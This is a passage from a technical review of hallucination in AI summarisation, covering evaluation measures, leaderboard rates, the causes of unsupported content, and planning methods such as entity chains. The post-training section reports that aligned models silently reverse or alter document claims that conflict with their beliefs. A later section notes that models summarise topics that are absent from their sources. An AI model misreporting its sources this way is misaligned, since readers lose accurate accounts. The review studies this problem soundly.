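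Measures that label whole summaries as faithful or unfaithful also favour shorter summaries. Suppose that each claim a model writes has a 2% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. A summary with five claims is then entirely faithful with probability 0.98⁵, or 90%, and one with 15 claims with probability 0.98¹⁵, or 74%. The share of supported claims would average 98% for both. Even that score can rise when a summary becomes shorter, if the model leaves out the claims that are hardest to get right, such as those that combine several facts. A planner that writes only a few questions for itself could improve its score in this way. Checking completeness as well as faithfulness would reveal this.

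Shortness alone doesn't make a model faithful. In the August 2025 results of Vectara's *hallucination-leaderboard*, the old model Flan-T5-large wrote the shortest summaries, averaging 21 words, and 18.3% of them contained hallucinations. Claude 4 Sonnet's summaries averaged 116 words, and 4.5% contained hallucinations. These are very different models, though, and the effect of length is easier to see with the same model, as in a comparison between a planner and its direct baseline.

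Question-answering measures may also favour models that plan with questions and answers, although this is a conjecture. A model trained on question-answer pairs may learn to write sentences that each answer one simple question with a short noun phrase. Measures such as QAGS and QAFactEval might then generate clearer questions from its summaries and find the answers more easily. Many of these measures' mistakes come from poor questions and wrong answers drawn from the source, so a planner whose summaries caused fewer of these mistakes would score higher even if the summaries contained just as many errors. The effect might be stronger if the same question-writing model had produced both the training data and the test questions.

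To test the conjecture, one could take summaries from a planner and its direct baseline that people judged equally faithful, and check whether the question-answering measure scores them equally. Until someone does, a gain that appears only on a question-answering measure is weaker evidence than one that also appears on an entailment measure or in human labels. This concern doesn't apply to the entailment score that Narayan and colleagues used for their planning models.

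### How often current models add unsupported content

Vectara's leaderboard covers more models than most tests, and its results show how much the reported hallucination rate depends on the documents. In the older version, Vectara gave each model 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and asked for a concise summary of each, based only on its text. Some models refused to summarise some documents, so the rates cover the 831 that every model summarised. HHEM-2.1 labelled each summary as consistent or hallucinated.

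By August 2025, many models had very low rates on this set. Ant Group's Finix-S1-32B had the lowest, at 0.6%. GPT-5 had 1.4% at its high reasoning setting, GPT-4o had 1.5%, and Claude Opus 4.1 had 4.2%. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo had 1.9%, lower than several far more capable models, so general ability is a poor guide to this score.

Small differences between the top models mean little. One summary is 0.12% of 831, so GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ by about one summary. False alarms also matter more when real errors are rare. If 1% of a model's summaries are hallucinated, and the detector flags 70% of those and 1% of the faithful ones, it will report a hallucination rate of about 1.7%. More than half of the summaries it flags will be faithful.

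The leading models had become hard to tell apart, so in November 2025 Vectara introduced a larger and harder set of more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, in fields such as law, medicine, finance and technology. About half are complex texts, such as a technical manual's description of how a chip starts up. The new prompt forbids inference and outside knowledge, and limits summaries to 20% of the original's length. HHEM still scores the summaries, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Each model's hallucination rate now covers only the articles it summarised, so a model could lower its rate by refusing difficult ones. Vectara therefore also publishes the share of articles each model summarised, and its chart of the 25 best models includes only those that summarised at least 95%.

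Rates were much higher on the new set. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate at launch, at 3.3%, and models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM were close behind. Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Rates were consistently higher for complex articles than for simple ones and generally rose with length. These figures describe the leading models of late 2025, and developers have released newer ones since.

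Vectara noted that the models with rates above 10% included many known for their reasoning. Older results are more mixed on whether reasoning before writing makes summaries less faithful, which would be a bad sign for planning. DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 14.3%, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason first. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same rate with reasoning (4.5%) as without it (4.4%), and GPT-5 did better at its high setting (1.4%) than at its minimal one (4.9%). The Claude and GPT-5 comparisons are more informative because only the amount of reasoning changes. However, they used short documents, and the high rates for reasoning models appeared on the longer and harder set. Reasoning text can also contain much besides a plan for the summary.

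Using a different judge and mix of tasks can change both the models' hallucination rates and their ranking. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives rates for twelve models, measured with FaithJudge, Vectara's newer method. For seven of these models, the table compares those rates with the results on Vectara's older set.

| Model | Older short set, HHEM (%) | FaithJudge (%) |
|---|---|---|
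| o3-mini, high setting | 0.8 | 12.52 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 1.2 | 11.94 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 15.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.0 | 11.94 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.3 | 20.74 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 16.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 7.7 | 9.78 |

The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate of the twelve models on the older set but the third lowest with FaithJudge. The judge is only one possible reason for such changes, because Tamber and colleagues also test tasks other than summarisation. GPT-4o's rate was higher still on FaithBench, where people found unwanted content in 40% of its summaries and at least a benign addition in two-thirds. The 40% figure is more than 25 times its rate on the short news articles, mainly because Bao and colleagues chose passages that were hard to judge. Neither rate is a reliable estimate of how often GPT-4o hallucinates in general.

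Vectara produced all of these rates, and it also sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations. Ding and colleagues, a separate team, collected human labels that provide a check. They judged about 6% or 22% of GPT-5's sentences to be faulty, depending on how strictly one counts, while Vectara counts whole summaries. If 6% of sentences were faulty and errors were independent, about 27% of five-sentence summaries would contain at least one faulty sentence (1 − 0.94⁵). Errors probably cluster in difficult summaries, which would make the true share lower.

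For GPT-5 alone, the reported hallucination rate ranges from 1.4% of summaries of short news articles to more than 10% on Vectara's harder set, and to 22% of sentences under a strict definition. These differences are larger than many of the gains one could expect from a new way of writing summaries, so a planner's rate from one study can't be compared with a direct baseline's rate from another. Both systems need to summarise the same documents and be scored by the same measure.

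## Why do models write things the source does not say?

Unsupported content has several causes, and a plan could plausibly affect only some of them. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) sorts the causes by whether they arise in the data, during training, or while the model is writing, and notes that causes from different stages can compound. Most experiments isolate one cause at a time, and some of the best used translation or image captions, so it isn't always clear how far the results apply to summaries.

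### Training on faulty references

A summariser often learns from pairs of documents and reference summaries. Maximum likelihood training adjusts the model to make each reference summary s as probable as possible given its document d, by minimising the average log loss, −log p(s | d). This loss grows without limit as the probability of a reference approaches zero, so training heavily penalises the model for ruling out anything the references contain, whether or not the documents support it.

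Suppose that 35 of every 100 headlines in the training data name a day that the article doesn't mention, and that nothing in the articles indicates which headlines will do so. If q is the probability that the model adds a day, its average loss on this one decision is

−0.35 log q − 0.65 log(1 − q)

A model that adds a day with probability q = 0.01 has a loss of 1.62 (using natural logarithms). The loss is lowest, at 0.65, when q = 0.35 and the model invents days as often as the references include them.

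In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a dataset of news articles and headlines, and found that 35% required facts missing from the article. For example, one article reported that Microsoft was unveiling a new operating system, and the headline added that businesses could get it on Thursday. An ordinary model had an average loss of 34.3 on headlines with new facts and 20.5 on the others, so a high loss is a rough sign that a reference headline contains facts missing from the article.

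Loss truncation makes use of this by first training the model on all the data, then continuing to train it while skipping the examples with the highest losses (60% of the examples in the experiment on headlines). Crowd workers rated how much of the information in each headline was in the article. Headlines from loss truncation averaged 3.79, compared with 3.63 for the human-written ones. An ordinary model scored 3.51 with beam search, a standard method that keeps several partial outputs and looks for the most probable complete one.

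However, the system that scored 3.79 also generated many headlines and chose at random from the most probable tenth. The comparison doesn't separate this step from the truncation, so the effect of skipping faulty references alone is unclear. Skipping examples with high losses also removes headlines that are accurate but unusual.

Imitation can't explain every error. In the 2020 study of XSum, about three-quarters of the journalists' references contained unsupported content, so a model that imitated them well would often add some too. But the systems misused material from the article more than twice as often as the journalists did, and they can't have learned that rate from the references. Current language models can also summarise from an instruction, without training on a dataset like XSum, so faulty references may matter less for them.

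### Exposure bias

During maximum likelihood training, the model predicts each word of a reference summary from the correct words before it. When it generates a summary, the preceding words are its own output, including any mistakes. This mismatch, called exposure bias, may lead the model to rely too much on what it has already written and too little on the source. For example, after writing "The Eiffel Tower, which opened in", it may add a year even if the source doesn't give one.

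Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, studied this in German-to-English translation. They trained models on medical texts and tested them on other material, including computing, law, the Koran and subtitles. One model translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it". It translated a line telling readers not to listen to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines", which sounds like a warning from a medicine leaflet.

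German speakers checked the translations and counted one as hallucinated if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. On the unfamiliar material, 33% of translations were hallucinated, compared with 1% on medical texts. Wang and Sennrich then trained the model further using minimum risk training, in which the model generates its own translations and learns to favour those closer to the reference. This avoids exposure bias because the model learns from its own output. The hallucination rate on unfamiliar material fell to 26%.

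They also compared the probabilities that the original model gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. The correct translations had clearly higher probabilities only for the first few words. After that the probabilities were similar, so once the model had begun a wrong sentence, the source did little to correct it.

Exposure bias was only part of the problem, since 26% is still far above 1%. Minimum risk training also rewards whole translations instead of single words, which could account for some of the improvement. Summaries also often contain a different kind of error. Onyshchuk and colleagues tried to detect hallucinations from a model's attention, the weights that determine how much each source word contributes to the next output word. For translations completely detached from their source, one of their scores ranked a hallucinated translation above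 a correct one about 94% of the time. When they applied the approach to summaries from the AggreFact benchmark, its balanced accuracy was only about 57%, little better than guessing. They explain that a summariser can attend to the right passage and still misrepresent it. The translation results therefore show that exposure bias can cause hallucination, but they don't measure how much hallucination it causes in summaries.

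### Uncertainty about the next word

When the source clearly determines the next word, a good model gives that word nearly all the probability. When it doesn't, the probability spreads over many words, and one that is simply common in the training data may come out ahead. Entropy measures this spread:

H = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

The sum covers every word w in the vocabulary. H is 0 when one word has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out.

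Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, had a model write sentences from Wikipedia tables. People judged 41.3% of sampled sentences with high average entropy to be faithful, compared with 78.9% at medium entropy and 99.0% at low. But only 46% of the high-entropy sentences were fluent, so high entropy may indicate a difficult input in general rather than hallucination specifically.

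In a separate experiment on image captions, Xiao and Wang trained five copies of each model. Disagreement among the copies predicted hallucinated objects better than the copies' average entropy did. Penalising disagreement while one model wrote its captions reduced hallucinated objects from 5.5% to 3.6%, but the captions also mentioned 11% fewer objects. For text generated from tables, a mild penalty raised the share of faithful sentences from 79% to 84%, but a stronger one brought it back to 80%, and fluency fell from 92% to 73%. They also point out that a very confident model can still hallucinate.

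van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, applied the idea to XSum. Their method changes how the summariser scores candidates for the next word whenever entropy reaches a set threshold:

score(w) = log p(w | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, d) − λ log p(w | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

The first term is the usual log probability of the word given the source d and the summary so far. The second comes from a separate language model that doesn't receive the source, and λ sets its weight. When λ = 1, the score is the pointwise mutual information between the word and the source, which measures how much more probable the source makes the word.

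Suppose a model is summarising the Eiffel Tower item and has written "The tower reopened on". The source says Thursday, but most reopenings in the training data were on a Friday. The probabilities below are invented.

| Next word | Probability with source | Probability without source | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.2 | Score, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 0.30 | 0.40 | −1.20 | −1.02 | −0.75 |
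| Thursday | 0.25 | 0.10 | −1.39 | −0.93 | −0.24 |
| appeal | 0.05 | 0.001 | −3.00 | −1.61 | 0.46 |

If eight other words have a probability of 0.05 each, the entropy is 2.06, so a threshold of 2 would activate the second term. Friday scores highest without the correction (λ = 0), and Thursday scores highest with a small one. With a larger correction, the highest-scoring word is "appeal", a poor choice that is so rare in this position that the second term raises its score a lot. This is a reason to apply the correction only when the model is uncertain. In van der Poel and colleagues' experiments, applying it to every word lowered the ROUGE score by 3.13%, compared with about 1% for the selective version.

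The evidence that this reduces hallucination is weak. In one of the two models tested, average entropy was 3.1 at the first word of an unsupported span and 2.4 at supported words. The other model showed a smaller difference in the same direction. But these words came from reference summaries written by journalists. No model could reliably predict a detail missing from the article, so high entropy there is unsurprising and doesn't show that a model's own errors begin when it is uncertain. In summaries the models wrote, the new score slightly improved one automatic measure of faithfulness and worsened another. There was no human evaluation.

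One of van der Poel and colleagues' examples shows both effects. In the article, a driver who had been drinking hit and killed an off-duty police support officer on a motorbike. With the new score, the stronger model replaced "a man" with the more specific "a drink-driver", but the weaker model wrote that the crash had killed a couple.

Words can also be common within a topic but not overall. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, hypothesise that a source's topic prompts the model to write what is typical of that topic and neglect the source's details. Their version of the score therefore compares a word's probability given the source with its probability given the topic, and they report better faithfulness on XSum. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained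 Faithful Summarization*, start from the related idea that unsupported content varies more than supported content when a model summarises the same document several times. Their method also scores each sentence against the source, so the results don't test that idea separately.

### Knowledge from pre-training

A language model absorbs a lot of information from its training text before it learns to summarise. This knowledge can lead it to add something true, such as Juncker's first name, but it can also replace what the source says. The knowledge isn't harmful overall. In the 2020 XSum study, the system that started from BERT hallucinated in somewhat fewer summaries than the similar one that started from random weights.

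Testing whether a model's knowledge overrides a source requires documents that contradict what the model has learned but are otherwise ordinary. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words per document. The two documents in a pair follow the same template and differ only in their main claim, which agrees with the model's knowledge in one and conflicts with it in the other. Both present the claim as the conclusion of a large study. If a document says a study confirmed that 2 + 2 = 5, a faithful summary reports that result instead of correcting it to 4.

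A language model judged the outputs, and its decisions about whether they were faithful agreed closely with human labels. The main measure is the faithfulness gap:

gap = faithful share for agreeing claims − faithful share for conflicting claims

If a model reports every document equally well, the gap is 0.

Some of the documents cover mathematics and plain facts unrelated to safety. Others cover political, moral or scientific questions on which a model is unlikely to have a confident answer. When Zahraei and colleagues asked 19 openly available models what each document concluded, the average gap was 9.5 percentage points for facts and mathematics and 0.5 for the open questions. The models therefore changed claims mainly when they had learned a definite answer. This is an extreme test, because few real documents state such obvious falsehoods so confidently. A more common case may be a source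 that is newer than the model's training data, such as a report that a country has a new prime minister.

### Long or multiple sources

A summary can't be reliable about text that the model never received. Systems have a maximum input length and often cut off whatever exceeds it. Van der Poel and colleagues, for example, cut their articles at 4,096 tokens. Doing this during training can also teach the model to write details that it can't find in its input, because an accurate reference summary may describe something in the missing part.

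Even when the whole source fits in the model's context window, the position of information within it can affect how faithfully the model summarises it. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) had several models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, summarise groups of documents or the sections of a long one. They used MiniCheck to match each summary sentence with the document that best supported it. On four of the six datasets, support scores tended to be lower for sentences about the middle documents than for those about the first and last.

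They then reordered the documents to put the most relevant ones first, in the middle or last, and had GPT-4o summarise them again. The table shows the resulting faithfulness scores.

| Source | Most relevant first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of scientific papers (ArXiv) | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Sections of medical papers (PubMed) | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| News articles (MultiNews) | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
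| Related scientific papers (MultiXScience) | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| Sets of 100 documents (SummHay) | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The middle was the worst position in only two of the five datasets, and for scientific and medical papers it was the best by a small margin. With 100 documents, the end was by far the best position. Wan and colleagues suggest that models concentrate on the end when the input is very long. Position clearly matters, but models do not consistently neglect the middle. The scores are automatic, and MiniCheck may have penalised sentences that correctly combined several documents, because it compared each sentence with one document at a time.

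Wan and colleagues tried two ways of dividing the work into steps: summarising each document separately and merging the results, and updating a running summary one document at a time. Both gave less faithful summaries than a plain prompt on every dataset they tried. Telling the model to focus on a particular part of the input helped somewhat, though less reliably when that part was in the middle.

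High published hallucination rates for summaries of multiple documents need careful interpretation because they can include accurate content. Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, report hallucination in up to 45% of the content in news summaries and up to 75% in conversation summaries. They asked five models for bullet points on a given topic and counted a point as hallucinated if it didn't match any on a list of expected points, even if it was accurate but off-topic or too general. When they checked summaries of two news articles by hand, fabrications made up no more than 9% of each model's errors. Another 9% to 37% misrepresented a detail, for example by presenting one person's opinion as a general view. For most models, the overall hallucination rate changed by no more than about five percentage points between two documents and ten.

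Belem and colleagues also asked models to summarise topics that the documents didn't discuss. The models had been told to say if they found nothing, but GPT-4o still wrote a summary in up to 44% of cases, and GPT-3.5 Turbo in up to 79%. The models did this more often when they were given more documents. The request itself can therefore lead a model to write something the source can't support, which matters for any method that asks the model questions.

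### Post-training

After pre-training, developers train a model further to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses. In preference optimisation, it then learns to favour the response labelled as better in each pair. Zahraei and colleagues found that this training can make a model change what a document says.

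They tested 22 checkpoints, which are saved versions of models of different sizes and stages of training. All 22 were less faithful to claims that conflicted with their knowledge, with gaps of 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points under a plain request for a one-sentence summary. An 8-billion-parameter model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning without safety data had the smallest gap, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest. In all three models below, the gap grew during preference optimisation.

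| Model | Gap after supervised fine-tuning | Gap after preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | 5.0 | 11.3 |

The errors also became harder to notice. On safety-related topics, the larger Tulu model stated the opposite of the document without warning in 6.2% of summaries before preference optimisation and 46.9% after it.

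Zahraei and colleagues propose that models learn from preference data that repeating a harmful claim is worse than misreporting a document. To test this, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without safety data. Without the safety data, the model was 7.5 points more faithful on safety topics after preference optimisation, but the overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2, so safety data can't explain most of it. They also changed the preference pairs to favour faithful summaries of conflicting claims, and the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7. This is stronger evidence that the choice of preferred responses matters, whatever the topic.

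Larger and more heavily aligned models tended to have larger gaps in faithfulness between agreeing and conflicting documents, and prompting them to reason step by step could widen the gap. Llama 3.1's gap was 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 with 70 billion, and reasoning first raised the larger model's gap to 40.7. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning left the gap at about 32 points but greatly reduced faithfulness on both kinds of document. It was faithful to only 42.4% of the agreeing documents and 10.3% of the conflicting ones, often because it treated them as parodies or thought experiments.

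This is a bad sign for planning, since a plan is also text that the model writes before its summary. But the reasoning prompt asked the model to think about the document's claims, which encouraged it to assess them, and a model can plan a summary without doing that. The result also didn't hold for 328 real posts containing health misinformation. Seven models were unfaithful to 37% to 46% of these posts with the plain prompt and 17% to 42% with the reasoning prompt. Almost none of the summaries reversed a post's claim, and the most common problem was hedging.

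Zahraei and colleagues' definition of hedging makes these rates hard to compare with others. They counted a summary as unfaithful if it replaced "confirmed" with "claims" or added a phrase such as "according to the document". Many such summaries would be faithful under the entailment definition, because a weaker statement can follow from a stronger one. Part of the measured gap therefore comes from differences in tone.

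They distinguish this behaviour, in which the model suppresses or alters content that is in the source, from hallucination, which they define as making up content that is not in the source. The two overlap under the broader definition that most summarisation research uses. Under that definition, a summary that states the opposite of its source is an intrinsic hallucination, whatever caused it, but a refusal to summarise is not a hallucination.

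### Which causes could a plan affect?

Planning seems most likely to help with exposure bias, uncertainty and long sources, because the model can select what to include before generating the wording. But the benefit depends on the plan's accuracy, and the model may be just as uncertain, or miss the same passages, when it generates the plan.

Planning is less likely to help with faulty reference summaries. If researchers derive the training plans from these summaries, the plans will contain the same unsupported details unless someone removes them. A plan also leaves the model's knowledge and preferences unchanged. Even an instruction to report only what the document states made five of the fifteen models in Zahraei and colleagues' tests worse, though it improved faithfulness by a median of 8.8 points across all fifteen. A plan might do better if it quoted the source's claims directly, since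 the model could then work from the original wording.

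## Why would planning first be expected to help?

Programs that turn data into text separated planning from writing long before they used neural networks. Puduppully, Dong and Lapata (2018), in *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning*, describe the traditional arrangement, in which one component selected and arranged the facts, another worked out the content and structure of each sentence, and a third produced the final wording. Gkatzia (2016), in *Content Selection in Data-to-Text Systems*, says that choosing which facts to convey is an important part of every such system.

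Neural networks replaced these components with a single model that generated text directly from data. The text was fluent but often omitted, repeated or invented facts, so some researchers brought planning back.

### Planning from data

In *Step-by-Step*, Moryossef, Goldberg and Dagan (2019) generated text from small sets of facts, such as that John was born in London and works for IBM. These two facts allow 12 structures, depending on which comes first, which way round each is stated and whether they share a sentence. A conventional program listed every possible plan and chose one using statistics from the training data. By design, each plan contained every fact exactly once and nothing else. A neural translation model then turned the plan into text, one sentence at a time.

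One of the researchers checked the output by hand, without knowing which system had written which text.

| Result for 440 facts | With a plan | Neural system without a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed correctly | 417 | 360 |
| Omitted | 6 | 41 |
| Worded wrongly | 17 | 39 |
| Additional facts, repeated or invented | 3 | 29 |

The two systems also differed in other ways, so the plan may not explain the whole improvement. Although the plans were perfect, the text still misstated 17 facts. When the facts came from subject areas in the training data, 98.9% of sentences included every name in their plan, compared with 66.7% for new subject areas.

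Puduppully and colleagues tried a harder task, writing reports of basketball games from tables with an average of 628 entries. Their neural planner chose a sequence of entries, and a second network wrote the report from them. According to an automatic check, 87.5% of the facts in the reports matched the table, compared with 74.8% for the best earlier system, and the reports also contained more facts. Human judges found more supported facts per sentence (4.90 against 3.19) and slightly fewer contradictions (0.90 against 1.09), but Puduppully and colleagues reported only the first difference as significant. Using plans from the human-written reports raised the automatic score only to about 89%, so a better plan would not have removed most of the remaining errors.

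In both systems, every item in the plan corresponds to an entry in the data, so the planner can't invent a fact. *Improving Quality and Efficiency in Plan-based Neural Data-to-Text Generation* (2019), a follow-up to *Step-by-Step*, calls its planning stage "completely verifiable". A news article doesn't come with a list of facts, so a summariser has to write its own plan, which may contain errors. The data-to-text results therefore show what an accurate plan can do, but not whether a summariser can produce one.

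### Questions under discussion

A summary could be planned as a series of questions, an idea that draws on linguistics. According to the theory of questions under discussion, each assertion in a text answers a question, usually an implicit one, and the answers raise further questions. For example, "A strike over pay closed the Eiffel Tower on Tuesday" might answer "What closed the Eiffel Tower?" and raise the question of when the tower reopened, which the next sentence would answer. The same sentence could also answer "What have the strikers done so far?", but the text would then probably go on to the pay talks. The questions help to explain why a fact belongs at a particular point, which a bare list of facts does not.

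Narayan and colleagues drew on this theory for their question-and-answer plans, although they did not implement any version of it directly. They cite earlier work in which people wrote a question for every assertion in a document, and software that partly automated the task for German.

The theory is about how texts are organised, and it doesn't predict that asking a question will make the answer accurate. But questions have a practical advantage, because a checker can look for their answers in the source. The Eiffel Tower item doesn't say when the tower opened, so a checker could remove that question from the plan. Questions can also cause errors. "Why did the tower stay closed until Friday?" assumes something false, and a model may try to answer it anyway, much as GPT-4o sometimes wrote summaries on topics that its documents didn't discuss.

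### Entity chains

Some of the same researchers had earlier tried a simpler kind of plan. *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (Narayan, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) introduced FROST, a method in which the model first writes an entity chain, a list of the names, dates and numbers that its summary will mention. The chain for the Eiffel Tower item might be "Eiffel Tower, Tuesday; Thursday", with the semicolon marking a new sentence. To create training data, software extracts the chain from each reference summary and puts it before the summary. The model then learns to write the chain and the summary as one continuous text.

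If b is the plan, the probability of the plan and summary together is

p(b, s | d) = p(b | d) × p(s | b, d)

The first factor is the probability of the plan given the source, and the second is the probability of the summary given both. A system could instead write the summary from the plan alone, using p(s | b). In their later paper on question-and-answer plans, Narayan and colleagues argue that this is risky because the plan would have to be accurate and contain everything the summary needs. Keeping the source available lets the model fill gaps in the plan, but also allows it to depart from the plan.

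A plan that the model computes from the source adds no information about the source, so a perfect summariser would gain nothing from planning. An imperfect one might still benefit from choosing its content before its wording, and committing to names and dates early might make it less dependent on the words it has just written. A short, explicit plan also gives a person or a program the chance to inspect and correct it before the model writes the summary. (A plan from a stronger model is a different case, because it brings in that model's better reading of the source.)

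### Results for FROST

Some evidence suggests that planning improves content selection. Narayan and colleagues trained an existing summariser, PEGASUS, with and without entity chains, and compared the names, dates and numbers in its summaries with those in the reference summaries. Planning raised the F1 score for this match from 49.9 to 53.2 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, and from 53.5 to 54.6 on XSum. Planning the whole summary in advance also worked better than planning each sentence just before writing it, which suggests that choosing content before starting on the wording helps.

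But a summary that mentions the same things as its reference can still be unfaithful, especially on XSum, where most references contain unsupported details. Narayan and colleagues therefore had people rate summaries from 1 (fully unfaithful) to 5 (fully faithful). They used 50 XSum articles that contained every name, date and number in their reference, and 50 that did not.

| System | Article contains all the reference's entities | Some are missing |
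|---|---|---|
| **Trained on all references** | | |
| Direct baseline | 4.20 | 3.15 |
| Planner | 4.22 | 3.11 |
| Planner with extra pre-training | 4.13 | 3.31 |
| The same, with absent entities removed | 4.09 | 3.53 |
| **Trained on filtered references** | | |
| Direct baseline | 4.39 | 3.37 |
| Planner | 4.27 | 3.43 |
| Planner with extra pre-training | 4.19 | 3.55 |
| The same, with absent entities removed | 4.41 | 3.85 |

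Planning alone made almost no difference. With all the references, the ordinary planner scored 0.02 higher than the direct baseline on one group of articles and 0.04 lower on the other. The planner with extra pre-training had been trained to plan on a large collection of web pages and news, so its results are harder to attribute to the plan. Narayan and colleagues conclude that planning does not ensure faithfulness, because faulty references can lead to faulty plans.

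Filtering the training data seemed to help more. Narayan and colleagues kept only the 62,700 examples, out of about 204,000, in which the article contained every entity in the reference. This raised the direct baseline's rating by about 0.2 points on both groups of articles, so the benefit doesn't depend on a planner. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level factual consistency of abstractive text summarization*, also found that filtering alone reduced invented names.

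Removing entities from the plan requires a planner. After the model writes its plan, a program deletes any entity, or part of one, that does not appear in the article, and the model writes the summary from the edited plan. In one example, the plan was "Walsall, Falkirk, Liam Leahy, two", and the summary said that Walsall had signed the Falkirk defender Liam Leahy on a two-year deal. The program deleted "Liam" and "two" because neither was in the article. According to the reference, the player's first name was Luke and the contract was for two years, so the program removed one error and one true addition. The new summary called him "Leahy" and said he had joined "on a free transfer", a detail that was not in the plan and that a check of names, dates and numbers would not cover.

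Combining filtering with removal gave the highest rating on the harder articles, 3.85. This was significantly higher than the ratings of most other systems, including both direct baselines, but not significantly higher than those of the planner with only filtering (3.55) or only removal (3.53). The experiment therefore can't establish how much each step adds to the other. On the easier articles, no differences were significant.

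The combination also lowered the ROUGE-L score on XSum from 39.8 to 35.8. Some loss is expected when the references contain details that the method is designed to remove. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the score barely changed, but the faithfulness ratings for all eight systems were already between 4.61 and 4.71, which left little room for improvement.

The program only checks whether an entity appears in the article, not what the summary says about it. To show that users can change a summary's topic, Narayan and colleagues replaced one plan with "Brent Crude, Unions". The article was about a warning from Lord Browne, former chief executive of BP, but the new summary attributed it to "the former chief executive of the Unions". The model can also add entities not in its plan. With removal but no filtering, about a quarter of the entities in its summaries of the harder articles were absent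 from the source, even though the program had deleted all such entities from the plans.

### Does a plan make the model more certain?

Narayan, Simões and colleagues (2022), in *A Well-Composed Text is Half Done! Composition Sampling for Diverse Conditional Generation*, tested whether planning makes a model more certain of what it writes. For one human-written summary, they measured the model's uncertainty about each name, date and number. Average uncertainty was 0.24 when the model had the summary's entity chain and 1.36 when it did not. This is unsurprising, because the chain already contained those entities.

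In this example, planning moved much of the uncertainty to an earlier stage without reducing the total. The negative log probability of the whole summary was 121 without a plan. With a plan, it was 47 for the plan and, judging from the reported average per token, about 94 for the summary, for a total of about 141. If the model chooses the wrong name in the plan, the plan will make it more confident about that name when it writes the summary.

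Narayan and colleagues also varied how the model chose its words. FROST normally uses beam search to look for the most probable plan and summary. Sampling picks each token partly at random, which produces more varied text but more errors. People rated the faithfulness of summaries of 50 difficult articles from each dataset on a scale of 1 to 4.

| Method | XSum | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, no plan | 2.52 | 3.78 |
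| Beam search for plan and summary | 2.63 | 3.74 |
| The same, with absent entities removed | 2.78 | 3.94 |
| Plan and summary both sampled | 2.11 | 3.08 |
| Only the plan sampled | 2.37 | 3.45 |
| Only the plan sampled, with absent entities removed | 2.75 | 3.89 |

On XSum, sampling the plan lowered the rating by 0.26 points, and sampling the summary as well lowered it by another 0.26, so errors in the plan mattered about as much as errors in the wording. After entities absent from the source were removed from the sampled plans, the summaries scored higher than those from the most probable plan without a check. This is better evidence for correcting plans than for making the model commit to them more firmly, since an unchecked plan again made little difference under beam search.

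### How accurate does a plan have to be?

Grenander and colleagues describe the expectation behind planning as a highly accurate plan and a summary that reflects it. A simple formula illustrates why both conditions matter. Let g be the share of a summary's claims that come from the plan, p the share of the plan's claims that the source supports, and h the share of the summary's other claims that it supports. If the model restates the plan's claims correctly, the share of supported claims in the whole summary is

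F = g × p + (1 − g) × h

Suppose a direct baseline gets 75% of its claims right, and a planner is equally accurate in its plan and in the rest of its summary, so p = h = 0.75. Then F is 0.75 for any g, and following the plan more closely makes no difference. If instead g = 0.6, p = 0.98 and h = 0.65, then F = 0.588 + 0.26, or about 0.85. This is similar to what Grenander and colleagues found when they supplied plans from a stronger model. With the same g and h, the plan would need to be at least 82% accurate to match the baseline's 0.75.

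An accurate plan doesn't prove that planning helped, because the model may put the easy claims in its plan and leave the difficult ones for later. If g = 0.6, p = 0.85 and h = 0.60, the plan is much more accurate than the rest of the summary, but F is still 0.75.

The assumption that the model restates the plan correctly is optimistic. In *Step-by-Step*, the text correctly expressed 417 of the 434 facts it mentioned, or 96%. If a summariser restated its plan with the same accuracy, and every misstatement produced an unsupported claim, the 0.85 in the example above would fall to about 0.82.

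The value of g can also be much lower than a study's adherence figure. Adherence often means the share of the plan that appears in the summary, whereas g is the share of the summary that comes from the plan. If all three of a plan's claims appear in a ten-claim summary, adherence is 100% but g is 0.3. With p = 0.98 and h = 0.65 as before, F would be about 0.75, no better than the direct baseline.

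## How does a question-answer blueprint work?

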